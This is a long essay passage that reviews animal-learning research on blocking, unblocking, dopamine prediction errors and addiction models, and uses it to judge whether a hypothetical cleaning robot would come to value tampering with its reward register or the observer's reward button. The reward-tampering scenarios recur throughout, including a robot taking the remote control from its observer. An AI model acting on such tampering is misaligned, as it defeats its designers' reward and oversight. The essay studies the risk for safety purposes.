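*Learning to predict* describes a learner that tracks its uncertainty about each weight and how the weights depend on each other. If it first sees two cues together with a reward and later sees one of them alone with the same reward, it lowers its estimate for the absent cue. This effect, called backward blocking, sometimes occurs in animals, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce it. If the true weights never change, the order of the trials doesn't affect this learner's final estimates, as with the ideal reasoner described earlier. It would still give the register little credit if it had seen the task earn reward without the register.

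The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts only the reward on the current trial. Temporal-difference learning extends it to rewards further ahead. Let V(s) be the value of the present state, meaning the total reward the agent expects from it, and let V(s′) be the value of the next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error becomes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

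and each weight changes by Δw = ηxδ. If γ is 0, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule again.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot already assigns a value of 1 to dropping a can into the bin. One step earlier, it sees a can, and that sight has no value yet. No reward arrives, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the sight of a can gains value. Animals learn in a similar way in second-order conditioning, where a cue comes to produce a response because it precedes another cue that already does.

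Blocking works much as before if two cues appear at the same moment. Once the sight of a can has a value of 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so if the robot then starts noticing the observer's camera whenever it sees a can, the camera gains no value.

### Blocking in dopamine neurons

The error in this equation resembles the activity of many dopamine-releasing neurons in the brain, which fire more when a reward is unexpected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, asked whether these neurons would also show blocking.

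Two monkeys learned that picture A preceded fruit juice and picture B preceded nothing. Picture X was then added to A and picture Y to B, and juice followed both pairs. The monkeys already expected juice after A, but juice after B surprised them. In the final test, X and Y each appeared alone, without juice. The monkeys licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 milliseconds after X. They had looked at all four pictures, so the blocking was not due to a failure to see X.

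The neurons responded in much the same way. Of the 85 tested with X and Y, 39 responded only to Y, 16 to both, 30 to neither, and none only to X. Waelti and colleagues thought the 16 neurons probably responded to X because it resembled the pictures that predicted juice, since 13 of them had also responded to B before it was ever paired with juice. When no juice followed Y, 30 of the 85 neurons fired less than usual at the time the juice was due, but only one did so when no juice followed X.

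The researchers also recorded how the neurons responded to the juice early in training with the pairs. The juice activated 19 of 38 neurons after B and Y, but only 9 after A and X. So the error signal was much smaller where the monkeys later showed they had learned little. These recordings show that the error signal and the learning are correlated, but they can't show that one causes the other.

The design gave X less chance to gain strength than the light had in Kamin's experiment. While the monkeys learned about the pairs, they still saw A alone with juice and B alone without it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the trials with A alone move its strength towards 1, so if X has gained any strength, the two together predict too much. The resulting negative errors lower X's strength to 0. Y is the only thing that distinguishes the rewarded trials with B from the unrewarded ones, so its strength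 moves towards 1, rather than the half it would have reached in Kamin's design.

The robot might benefit in the same way. Suppose it discovers the register early and the register gains a value of 0.26. If the robot often cleans without thinking about the register and still receives its reward, the task's value will rise towards 1. Whenever the robot then thinks of both, it will predict too much reward, and the register will lose some of its value. This could undo a failure of blocking, but only if the robot keeps receiving reward while thinking only of the task. If it often received reward while thinking only of the register, the register would gain value for the same reason.

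### Theories in which the animal stops paying attention

Blocking doesn't by itself show that animals learn from a shared prediction error. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguished theories in which the outcome loses its ability to produce learning, as in Kamin's account and the Rescorla-Wagner rule, from theories in which the cue becomes harder to learn about. In Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 theory, which is of the second kind, an animal pays less attention to a cue that predicts the outcome worse than other cues do. A rat that already fears the noise soon ignores the light because the light adds nothing to what the noise predicts.

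Pearce and Hall proposed that an animal attends to a cue as long as the events that follow it are surprising. When the light appears with a shock that the noise already predicts, the rat isn't surprised and stops learning about the light. In this theory only the size of the surprise matters, not its direction, so an unexpected reward and the unexpected omission of one both hold attention. Waelti and colleagues thought the Rescorla-Wagner error better fitted the neurons they recorded, because the neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected and less when an expected reward was omitted.

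The two kinds of theory differ most about the robot when its rewards later become surprising. If blocking happens only because no error is left, the robot will then learn about the register as readily as ever. If the robot has instead learned to ignore the register, the surprise might at first add little to the register's value.

Both attention theories predict that an animal will learn something about an added cue on its first trial, because it needs at least one trial to learn that the cue is redundant. Kamin had already found evidence of this. After the usual blocking procedure, he gave rats four trials in which the light alone ended in shock, to see whether they learned faster than rats that had never seen the light. They did, with a median ratio of 0.28 compared with 0.38. Another group, which had seen the light with the noise on only one trial, also scored 0.28, so all the blocked rats'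 measurable learning about the light had come from the first trial on which it appeared.

Kamin thought the new light had made the rats less sure a shock was coming, so the shock surprised them a little. If noticing something new also briefly disturbs a robot's predictions, even one that normally predicts its reward perfectly might give the button some value when it first notices the button.

Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, tested whether blocking occurs in crickets on the first trial with an added cue. Earlier attempts to show blocking in fruit flies had failed, and the results in honeybees were disputed. One group of crickets received a visual pattern with a water reward four times, then the pattern and an odour together with water once. Their preference for the odour did not increase. A second group,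 which had first received the pattern and the water separately, did come to prefer the odour after a single trial with it. The attention theories predict that the first group would also learn to prefer the odour.

The researchers also checked whether the crickets had stopped noticing the odour. Crickets often extend and vibrate the feelers near their mouths when they smell food. Those trained with the pattern did this about as often as the others when presented with the odour and pattern together, so they had apparently noticed the odour.

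Terao and colleagues then looked for blocking without a second cue. They injected crickets with epinastine, a drug that interferes with the chemical messenger octopamine, and gave them four trials of an odour with water. According to their model of the cricket's brain, the drug should prevent the crickets from learning to respond to the odour but still allow the odour to predict water. The next day, the crickets received one more trial without a new injection. They didn't learn to prefer the odour, as would be expected if the prediction formed the day before had blocked learning. The researchers called this effect auto-blocking. Crickets that had been given the drug but had received the odour and water separately learned normally from the one later trial.

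They concluded that only prediction-error theory can explain the result, since its rivals need two cues to compete. But Pearce and Hall's theory could also explain it. If the odour had come to predict water under the drug, the water would no longer have been surprising, and by their reasoning the crickets should have stopped attending to the odour. The single trial with odour and pattern is stronger evidence against Pearce and Hall, but it conflicts with what Kamin's rats learned on their first trial with the light, perhaps because the two species differ.

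Auto-blocking is more of a problem for another rival, the comparator hypothesis. According to this theory, an animal does learn about the added cue, but during the test it compares that cue with the first one and responds only weakly. It might respond more strongly later. *Learning to predict* cites experiments in which animals began to respond to the added cue after researchers repeatedly presented the first one without the outcome. Kamin had tried the same thing with 12 trials of noise without shock, and his rats still did not fear the light. If the comparator hypothesis did apply to the robot, the register could seem to have no value while cleaning brought reward, and start to attract the robot once cleaning stopped bringing reward.

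## How dependable blocking is in animals

After Kamin, psychologists came to expect any theory of learning to explain blocking, and they reported the effect in rats, rabbits, honeybees and snails. However, *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes 15 experiments in rodents, none of which produced a statistically significant blocking effect. The experiments began when Tom Beckers, a psychologist at KU Leuven in Belgium, looked for a procedure that would dependably produce blocking so that he could study the processes behind it. He expected little trouble because he had obtained the effect before.

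### Fifteen failures to replicate

The experiments followed the same stages as Kamin's, with either a shock or food as the outcome. Unlike Kamin's control rats, the control animals also had a first stage, in which they learned about a different cue.

| Experiments | Animals | Outcome | Animals per group | Trials with the first cue alone | Trials with both cues | Response to the added cue in both groups |
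|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Mice | Shock | 10–12 | 6–54 | 3–12 | Strong in two experiments, absent in two |
| 5–6 | Rats | Shock | 12 | 12 | 4 | Strong |
| 7–10 | Rats | Shock | 4 | 12 | 4 | Strong |
| 11–14 | Rats | Food | 6–12 | 60–100 | 20 | Clear |
| 15 | Rats | Food | 30 | 150 | 50 | Absent |

The last experiment copied a published one as closely as possible. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used 30 rats per group, compared with 14 in the original. If blocking was as strong as in the original, they had a 93% chance of detecting it.

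A study can miss a real difference, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are with and without a blocking effect. The results of four experiments were at least three times as probable without a blocking effect as with one, and the other 11 were inconclusive. Together, the results of all 15 experiments were about eight times as probable without one.

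Not all of these failures count against the finders-keepers argument. A blocking effect is a difference between two groups, whereas the argument is about how much value the register gains. In experiments 2, 3 and 15, neither group responded to the added cue, probably because the accompanying cue overshadowed it. In experiment 15, the added cue was a bright light, and the rats began to learn about it once it was the only cue paired with food. A robot that learned like these animals would place no value on the register, whichever concept it had learned first.

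Experiment 4 casts more doubt on how dependable blocking is. The mice had 54 trials in which the first cue ended in a shock, and then only 12 with a tone added. Their suppression ratio for the tone was 0.19, compared with 0.17 in the control group, so both groups clearly feared it. A robot that learned like these mice would come to value the button about as much as if it had not learned the task first.

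Maes and colleagues suspect that the published record makes blocking look too dependable. Researchers who failed to find it may not have published, and some successes may come from unsuitable control groups. For example, Kamin's control rats, unlike his blocking group, had received no shocks before the second stage. If the blocking group had grown used to shocks, it might have learned less about any new cue. Kamin's work largely rules this out, because other rats that had received shocks with the noise, but had then stopped fearing it, learned about the light almost normally.

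The same criticism is harder to dismiss for the monkeys whose dopamine neurons showed blocking. Picture Y appeared with a picture that had predicted nothing, which may have made Y unusually easy to learn about. The difference between X and Y may therefore exaggerate how much picture A blocked learning about X.

The researchers don't doubt that blocking exists. When they added 11 comparisons from earlier experiments Beckers had taken part in, the combined results were more than 100 times as probable with a blocking effect as without one. Those experiments closely resembled experiments 5 and 6, with 12 trials of one sound and then 4 trials of two sounds together. They used male rats instead of females and slightly stronger shocks, but nobody knows whether either difference mattered, so it is hard to say whether a robot would meet the conditions for blocking.

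### Similar cues and conspicuous ones

The psychologist Fabian Soto argued in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* (2018) that existing theory predicts most of these failures. He questioned the Rescorla-Wagner rule's assumption that the first cue keeps its full strength when another cue joins it. If an animal treats the pair as partly new, only some of that strength carries over. Suppose a tone has a strength of 1, but the tone and a click together make the rat expect the shock with a strength of only 0.6. The shock then produces an error of 0.4, so the rat can learn about the click.

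Soto argued that animals are more likely to merge two cues in this way if the cues are alike. In ten of the 15 experiments, both cues were sounds. In three others, neither group responded to the added cue, so there was nothing to block. This left only experiments 1 and 4, in which mice learned about a light before a tone joined it. Soto suggested that these two might have failed by chance, or because mice notice tones much more than lights.

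Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018), in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, replied that this explanation came after the fact. Two of the three models Soto used predict weak responses to the added cue in both groups, but most of the animals in their experiments had responded strongly. The third model fits only if the animals treated the two cues as practically the same. Other researchers had often found blocking with two sounds, as Beckers had in his earlier experiments. Soto acknowledged such findings and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested his prediction directly.

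In their reply, the researchers also calculated that if each of the ten experiments with two sounds had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, the probability that all ten would miss it is below 0.01%. But the 70% comes from the size of the effect in published studies, which the same researchers suspect give too favourable a picture. Four of the ten experiments had only four rats per group. If blocking were only as strong as in the study that experiment 15 copied, an experiment of that size would detect it about a quarter of the time. The failures are therefore less surprising than the calculation suggests, although ten in a row are still some evidence that blocking is not dependable.

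Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, sided with Soto and objected that the experiments differed too much from Kamin's. Kamin had chosen a noise and a light that were equally easy for rats to learn about, whereas the mice in the first three experiments learned readily about a tone but barely learned about a light. Some of the cues also shared a rhythm. In experiment 1, half of the blocking group learned about a flashing light before a pulsing tone was added. Seraganian pointed to dogs that had learned to respond to a pulsing tone and then responded to a pulsing light the first time they saw it. The mice's fear of the flashing light might have spread to the tone in the same way.

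Seraganian also criticized the researchers for averaging each animal's responses over several test trials, though this criticism is weaker. He argued that averaging hides blocking because responses fade in both groups once the outcome stops coming. But the study that experiment 15 copied also had ten test trials, and it did find blocking.

Similarity could weaken the robot's protection in two ways. The thought "the observer has seen the rubbish in the bin" contains the thought of rubbish in the bin, so the two are at least as alike as a tone and a click. If the robot treats the longer thought as partly new, it may predict too little reward when it first has that thought. The task concept would then stop predicting the reward well just as the robot discovered the observer, contrary to the third premise. Value might instead spread from one thought to the other because they are similar, without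 any prediction error, contrary to the first premise. These problems affect the observer's judgement more than the register, because a number in the register is much less like a clean floor.

### When good performance is not enough

The amount of training with the first cue also matters, and an animal's behaviour may not show whether it has had enough training. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, trained mice to expect a sugar pellet after a light. One group of 16 mice had 80 trials with the light and another group had 200, while a control group learned about a different cue. All three groups then received the light and a noise together before each pellet.

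By the end of the first stage, mice with 80 trials visited the food tray about as often during the light as mice with 200. But only the mice with 200 trials later responded less to the noise than the control group. When the researchers swapped the cues, 80 trials with the noise were enough to block learning about the light. Soto mentioned this result as a possible explanation for the failures in experiments 1 and 4, where the mice had only 6 and 54 trials with the light. Those mice were learning about shocks, though, and animals may need fewer trials to learn about a shock than about a pellet.

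The Rescorla-Wagner formula given earlier allows such a difference if mice learn slowly about lights. With a learning rate of 0.005, it predicts about 33% blocking after 80 trials and 63% after 200. The mice's visits to the food tray could have reached their maximum while their prediction of the pellet was still improving.

A robot that cleans flawlessly could likewise still be underestimating its reward. If it discovered the button at that point, the remaining prediction errors could give the button value. Unlike Sanderson and colleagues, the robot's designers may be able to read its predicted reward directly. If they instead judge the third premise by how well the robot cleans, they may conclude too early that it holds.

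Short training might also explain why a more recent study failed to find blocking in people. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (Deery and Commins, 2025) tested 60 volunteers on finding a hidden target in a virtual pool. The blocking group had eight trials with a bright light on the north wall, then eight more with a green square added on the east wall. When only the square remained, this group spent 54% of its time in the correct quarter of the pool. Two control groups spent 59% and 46%, and the differences were not significant. Two earlier studies that did find blocking gave people 16 and 20 trials in the first stage.

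Deery and Commins suggested instead that people build a mental map and add new landmarks to it even when they don't need them. If so, the result fits Byrnes's account better than it first appears to, because his agent also adds facts to its world-model without needing a surprising reward. The first premise applies only to the agent's values. The volunteers had learned where the target was relative to the square, but the experiment did not measure whether the square had become attractive to them.

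### Unlearned or merely unexpressed

An animal that doesn't respond to an added cue may have learned nothing about it, or may have learned something it doesn't show. According to the comparator hypothesis, described earlier, the second explanation is right, and the animal can learn about the added cue even when the outcome doesn't surprise it.

According to the hypothesis, the rats in Kamin's experiment would have formed links from the light to the shock, from the noise to the shock and from the light to the noise. When the light came on alone, it would have directly made a rat expect a shock and also reminded it of the noise, which had its own link to the shock. The rat would have responded to the light only if the direct expectation was stronger than the one that came through the noise.

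For example, suppose the link from light to shock has a strength of 0.8, and the links from light to noise and from noise to shock each have a strength of 0.9. The indirect expectation is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, slightly above 0.8, so the rat doesn't respond to the light. If a researcher repeatedly sounds the noise without a shock (extinction), the link from noise to shock might fall to 0.1. The indirect expectation would then fall to 0.09, and the rat would fear the light without any further training with it.

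Kamin's 12 trials of noise without shock may have been too few to restore responding to the blocked cue. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller (1999), in *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS*, gave rats 800 extinction trials with the first cue (the "blocking CS", or conditioned stimulus), and the rats then responded to the blocked cue. Responding recovered only to the cue that had accompanied the extinguished one, so the rats had not simply become more fearful in general.

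Recovery doesn't always happen. In seven experiments with rats learning about food, extinguishing the first or stronger cue left responses to its companion unchanged or made them weaker, which suggests that those rats had learned little about the companion. Even when responding does recover, the rat may not have learned about the companion earlier. It might raise its estimate of the absent light when it finds that the noise no longer predicts shocks, much as the uncertainty-tracking learner described earlier lowers its estimate of an absent cue.

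Either process could affect the robot. Suppose the observer stops pressing the button, and the robot then drops rubbish into the bin hundreds of times without reward. The press is absent each time, just as the blocked cue was absent when Blaisdell's rats received the first cue alone. As the task loses value, the press could become attractive to the robot, even though the robot has had no new experience of it and earlier tests found no attachment to it.

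If the comparator hypothesis is right about a learner, the first premise is false for that learner, because the link between the press and reward would form without a prediction error. But the hypothesis is about animals, and it applies to a robot only if the robot's choices depend on a similar comparison. If a robot followed the Rescorla-Wagner rule exactly, a value close to zero would mean that the link was weak, not that the robot had learned a strong link and wasn't acting on it.

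Besides producing a response, a recovered cue may give significance to a cue that comes before it and block learning about a new one. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) found that an overshadowed cue could do neither at first, but could do both after they extinguished the stronger cue that had overshadowed it. If the button press recovered like this, it could give value to the steps leading up to it, such as taking the remote control from the observer. It could also block learning about a new task that the designers introduced to replace cleaning, because the press would already predict the reward.

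Another possible explanation, from attention theories, is that the animal has learned to ignore the blocked cue. In *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention*, Allen, Padilla and Gluck (2002) rejected that explanation for rabbits that learn to blink in response to a signal, and took their results as indirect support for error correction. A robot that learned like those rabbits would lack the extra protection that learned inattention might provide.

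### When the first cue strengthens learning about the second

Experiments with flavours can reverse the usual results. An animal that feels sick after drinking something avoids its taste and smell. When a taste and an odour are presented together from the start, the taste sometimes strengthens the aversion to the odour instead of overshadowing it, an effect called potentiation. Augmentation is the corresponding reversal of blocking. If an animal already avoids one flavour and then receives it with a second flavour before illness, it learns a stronger aversion to the second than it would if the first were new.

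Batson and Batsell (2000), in *Augmentation, not blocking, in an A+/AX+ flavor-conditioning procedure*, found augmentation with the same two stages that normally produce blocking. Too little training probably doesn't explain this, because Batsell, Curley and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing trial number produces augmentation, not blocking, in flavor-aversion conditioning*, still found augmentation after giving more trials. In Sanderson's mice, by contrast, more trials with the light had produced blocking.

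One explanation is that the animal links the two flavours, so the second reminds it of the first, which it already avoids. Allswede, Curley and colleagues tested this by extinguishing the aversion to the first flavour after training. The aversion to the second flavour also weakened, as expected if it depended on the first, although earlier tests of this kind had given conflicting results. In a related experiment on potentiation, researchers instead paired the taste with illness again, which strengthened the aversion to the odour.

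The register could gain value from the task in a similar way. If the number in the register reminded the robot of rubbish in the bin, the thought of the number might become attractive without any prediction error. Augmentation would then be a more serious problem for the finders-keepers argument than a failure of blocking, because the register could gain more value when the robot valued the task more.

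It is unclear how far this effect extends beyond food and drink. Abe (2016), in *Is Augmentation a Threat to Behaviorally-Based Interventions for Anticipatory-Vomiting and Nausea*, noted that all demonstrations until then had mixed the two flavours in one liquid, presented them at the same time and used an unfamiliar second flavour. The robot's situation is partly similar, since the register changes almost as soon as the rubbish lands and is unfamiliar when the robot discovers it. But an animal has good reason to treat the taste and smell of a food as one thing, whereas the robot may have no such reason to treat a bin and a number that way.

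Stopping the reward for cleaning should also affect borrowed value and hidden value differently. Extinguishing the first cue made Blaisdell's rats respond more to its companion, but made the animals tested by Allswede and colleagues respond less. Designers could look for the same difference by measuring how often the robot chooses the button, letting it clean for a long time without reward, and then offering it the button again. The robot should choose the button less often than before if the button's value was borrowed from the task, and more often if the task had been hiding an attachment to the button.

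## When more or different reward undoes blocking

Blocking depends on the outcome matching what the first cue predicts. If the outcome changes when the added cue appears, animals often learn about the added cue, an effect psychologists call unblocking. A larger reward can cause this, and a robot that wrote a large number into its own register would be giving itself a larger reward. In animals, a smaller outcome or an equally good outcome of a different kind can also restore learning.

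### Larger, smaller and different outcomes

Kamin produced unblocking by strengthening the shock. His rats first learned that a noise ended in a shock of 1 milliampere. When he added the light, he raised the shock to 4 milliamperes, and the rats came to fear the light. The psychologist Peter Holland later produced unblocking by giving rats more food than the first cue had led them to expect.

Suppose that, under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the weak shock supports an associative strength of 1 and the strong shock a strength of 2. The noise has reached 1 when the light is added, so the strong shock leaves an error of 1. If the cues are equally salient, each gains half of this error, and the noise ends at 1.5 and the light at 0.5. In rats trained with both cues and the strong shock from the start, each cue would instead reach 1. The light therefore shares only the strength added by the stronger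 shock, and the noise keeps the strength it already had.

In a 1976 study, Anthony Dickinson, Geoffrey Hall and Nicholas Mackintosh reduced the outcome instead. Their rats first learned that a cue came before two shocks a few seconds apart. The researchers then added another cue and left out the second shock. These rats learned more about the added cue than rats that still received both shocks, even though leaving out a shock made the trials less unpleasant.

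The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite. If two shocks support a strength of 2 and one shock supports 1, the error is −1. The first cue falls to 1.5 and the added cue to −0.5, so the added cue should become a signal of safety. Pearce and Hall's theory fits the result better, because the missing shock is also a surprise. The rat keeps attending to the added cue, and the shock that still arrives can make the rat fear that cue. Mackintosh's theory can also accommodate the result. A cue that appears just as the outcome changes isn't redundant, so the rat has less reason to ignore it.

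In a 2011 study, McDannald, Lucantonio and colleagues taught rats that different visual cues predicted particular foods in particular amounts. They then added sounds to the visual cues and changed either the amount of food or its kind. The rats learned about sounds that came with more food, and also about sounds that came with a different but equally valuable food. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, prevented learning from a change of kind but not from an increase in amount, so the two forms of learning probably depend on partly separate processes.

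An error in total reward can't explain why the rats learned when the kind of reward changed, because the total stayed the same. They could have learned if they predicted several features of a meal, such as its flavour, and each prediction had its own error. In Byrnes's picture, the brain has many small predictors, so it could learn this way.

| Change in the outcome | Rescorla-Wagner rule | Pearce and Hall's theory | Separate predictions for each feature |
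|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Unblocking | Unblocking | Unblocking |
| Smaller | The added cue signals safety | Unblocking | The added cue signals that the missing part won't come |
| Different but equally good | Blocking | Unblocking, if a change of kind counts as a surprise | Unblocking |

Pearce and Hall's theory explains the most findings here, although the results with crickets are evidence against it. Learning from errors in predicting total reward explains only why a larger outcome undoes blocking.

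The effect of penalizing the robot for thinking about the register depends on which theory describes how it learns. Suppose its designers can tell when it is thinking about the register, and they cut its reward from 1 to 0.5 whenever it does so while cleaning. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the error of −0.5 would lower the task's value to 0.75 and the register's to −0.25, making the register slightly repellent. But if the robot learned like the rats that didn't receive an expected shock, the penalty could draw its attention to the register, and the remaining reward could then make the register attractive.

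Changing the kind of reward matters only if the robot receives more than one kind. Suppose it receives one number for clean floors and another for politeness, and learns separate values for each. If the observer starts rewarding politeness instead of cleaning, the total may stay at 1, but the politeness reward will be higher than the robot predicted, so a concept it discovers at that moment could gain value. If the robot received only the total, and the total stayed at 1, there would be no prediction error.

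### Producing the error without changing the reward

In these experiments the researchers changed the outcome and inferred that a prediction error had followed. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, kept the outcome the same and tried to produce the error directly. Their experiment could show whether dopamine neurons cause learning, which the recordings from monkeys could not.

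The researchers used rats whose dopamine neurons they could activate with a laser through an optical fibre in the brain. Over 14 or 15 sessions, the rats learned that they could get sugar water from a port in the wall while a sound played. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. The sound would normally have blocked learning about the light, but each time the sugar water arrived, a one-second burst of laser pulses made the dopamine neurons fire as if the sugar water had been better than expected.

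One comparison group received the same bursts between trials, when there was no sugar. Another received the laser with the sugar but lacked the genetic change that let it activate the neurons. The first time the flashing light appeared alone the next day, the rats whose neurons had been activated with the sugar spent more time at the port than either comparison group. A burst of dopamine activity could therefore restore the learning, but only if it came with the sugar.

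However, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance when averaged over all three test trials (p = 0.055). When the same researchers first demonstrated ordinary blocking with these cues, they had found the reverse, with a clear difference over three trials but not on the first. The experiment had 28 rats in three groups, so some of this may be noise.

Their other experiments gave stronger results. Rats that had learned to expect sugar during a sound stopped getting it and instead received a burst whenever the sugar was due. These rats visited the port much more than the comparison groups did, even the next day, when they received neither sugar nor bursts. So an artificial error can slow the unlearning of an old prediction as well as help create a new one.

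Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the bursts simply made the sugar taste better, which would mean the outcome really had improved. They gave rats two sugar solutions, one flavoured with grape and the other with tropical punch, and paired only one of them with the bursts. The rats did not come to prefer it. The researchers also considered whether the bursts were a second reward, which the rats learned to predict from the light. They thought this unlikely because it seemed to require a separate error for each cue, and separate errors wouldn't produce blocking.

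That reply is inconclusive because, if the rats added the sugar and the burst into one total, a single shared error would restore learning just as a larger meal does. The rats would also poke their noses into a hole just to get the bursts. The flavour test is therefore the better evidence that the laser mimicked an error and did not just add a reward.

For the robot, the laser corresponds to tampering with the update, the last step in the process. The register would still hold 1, as the robot predicted, but the learning rule would update values as though the reward had been higher. Even if the task predicted the reward perfectly, it could not prevent the register from gaining value, because the robot's prediction would not cancel the false error.

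### Value, or knowledge of what comes next

When the light flashes, a rat may run to the port because the light has gained value. Or it may have learned only that the light predicts sugar, which it wants as much as it always did. The difference matters because the finders-keepers argument is only about value.

Psychologists can sometimes tell whether an animal is acting on knowledge of an outcome or on stored value by making the outcome unpleasant. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), David Redish gives the example of a rat that presses a lever for cheese and later becomes sick after eating cheese. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so because it expected cheese, but carries on, at least for a while, if pressing itself had gained value. Rats usually stop after a little training and carry on after a lot, so the same experiment can find knowledge at one stage of training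 and stored value at another.

Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, found that dopamine errors also help rats learn that one neutral event follows another. This learning involves no reward, so the errors must be able to convey more than an amount of value. In three experiments reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), the same group activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning about cues, with and without rewards. The rats learned what came after the cues, whether that was food or another cue, but the cues did not gain value.

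The frequency of the stimulation may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* (2024), stimulation at 20 pulses a second, the rate Steinberg and colleagues used, can teach rats about a cue without giving the cue value. At 50 pulses a second, the rats treated the stimulation as a reward and worked hard for it. Stimulation might thus act as a prediction error at a moderate frequency and as a reward at a high one.

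Evidence from monkeys points towards value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by juice plus dopamine stimulation. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they preferred the picture that led to stimulation, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it. However, the monkeys might have used the picture only as a guide to the stimulation, so the experiment doesn't show that they valued the picture for its own sake.

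Sharpe's results limit what we can infer about the robot from unblocking in rats. The robot's prediction errors change its values because its designers wrote the learning rule that way. If dopamine errors mostly teach rats which events follow which, then an unblocked rat resembles a robot that has updated its world-model, and the experiments provide little evidence about what the robot would come to want. The same limit applies to blocking, because a rat that fails to learn about the light may have missed a fact about the world without any change in what it values.

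### Drugs as rewards that prediction may not cancel

Addictive drugs could undo blocking, as Steinberg's laser did. When a rat learns that a cue predicts food, the cue begins to trigger a burst of dopamine, and the food itself soon triggers little. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, contrast this with cocaine, which acts directly on the dopamine system and so keeps raising dopamine even after the rat has learned to expect the drug.

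Redish turned this difference into a model of addiction in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). He started from temporal-difference learning and changed the error to

δ = max{γᵈ[R(s′) + V(s′)] − V(s) + D(s′), D(s′)}

Here *s* is the state before the agent takes the drug and *s′* is the state in which it receives the drug. *R* is the ordinary reward, *V* is value, and γᵈ discounts the reward for a delay of length *d*. *D* is the extra dopamine that the drug produces. The error is the larger of the two terms in the curly brackets, so it can never fall below *D*. If *D* is 0 and the outcome is no worse than expected, the formula gives the usual error.

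In Redish's simulations, *R* was 1 and *D* only 0.025. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, there is no discounting, and nothing of value follows the drug. The value of the earlier state first rises to about 1, as it would for food. After that, the error stays at 0.025, so each dose adds 0.005 to the value. It reaches 2 after another 200 doses and 3 after 400, and it keeps rising for as long as the agent takes the drug.

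The value grows endlessly because of the "max". If the drug added *D* to the ordinary error, the value would rise to 1.025 and stop, because the agent would learn to expect the drug's full effect. The drug would then be a slightly better reward, and one cue for it could block another. Redish's model depends on the stronger assumption that no prediction, however high, can cancel the drug's contribution.

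From this he predicted that cocaine would not support blocking. If a tone already predicts cocaine and a light is added, each dose still produces an error of at least *D*, so the light gains value. Redish thought the brain would compensate to keep values from growing without limit. The model behaved similarly when he made dopamine 1% less effective with every dose, which kept all the values finite.

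In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested Redish's prediction that cocaine would not support blocking and found that it did. Another of his predictions failed in a 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, and the researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to Redish's model, every dose, even a small one, should have raised the remaining lever's value, but the rats did not behave as though it had.

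The blocking result may not refute the model. With the numbers above, an added cue would gain only 0.2 after 40 pairings, which an experiment could easily miss. Timing may matter too. Keiflin and Janak note that an injection of cocaine raises dopamine after a delay and for a long time, without a clear link to particular events. Steinberg's bursts restored learning only when they came with the sugar, so cocaine's slower, less precisely timed rise may strengthen a cue only weakly.

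*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) accepted the blocking result and revised the formula to account for it. In the revised formula, long exposure to cocaine raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal. The drug's extra dopamine then has to exceed a higher threshold to count as a surprise, which allows one cue to block another. Addiction can still develop because the higher threshold also weakens the effect of ordinary rewards.

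In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues tested blocking in the same rats with both food and nicotine. Redish reports that all the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine. The exceptions responded unusually strongly to nicotine, and they learned about the added cue as though the drug were still surprising. These rats showed normal blocking with food, so it is unlikely that they were just poor at blocking.

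Redish regards this as the result his model predicted, and argues that the model may apply only to the minority of animals that become addicted. But his original forecast covered cocaine and other drugs of abuse in general. The formula fits the nicotine results if *D* is large in a few rats and close to 0 in the rest, but the forecast didn't include this difference between rats. An ordinary prediction error could also explain the exceptions. Repeated doses of a drug can make the dopamine system more sensitive to it, so for some rats each dose may have been slightly better than they expected.

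*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) similarly suggests that unpredictable rewards can act somewhat like drugs because the prediction error never settles at zero. But if positive and negative surprises are equally common and equally effective, they cancel out over time, and an added cue should gain little value. Gambling might resemble a drug in this respect only if gamblers learn more from wins than from losses.

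How hard a rat works for a drug is also a poor guide to what it will choose. Rats press a lever more times for a dose of cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a choice between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Other researchers later found a minority that chose cocaine. A robot that worked hard to reach its register might similarly leave the register alone when there was a dirty floor in front of it, so designers would need to test which one it chooses when both are available.

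### The first successful tampering

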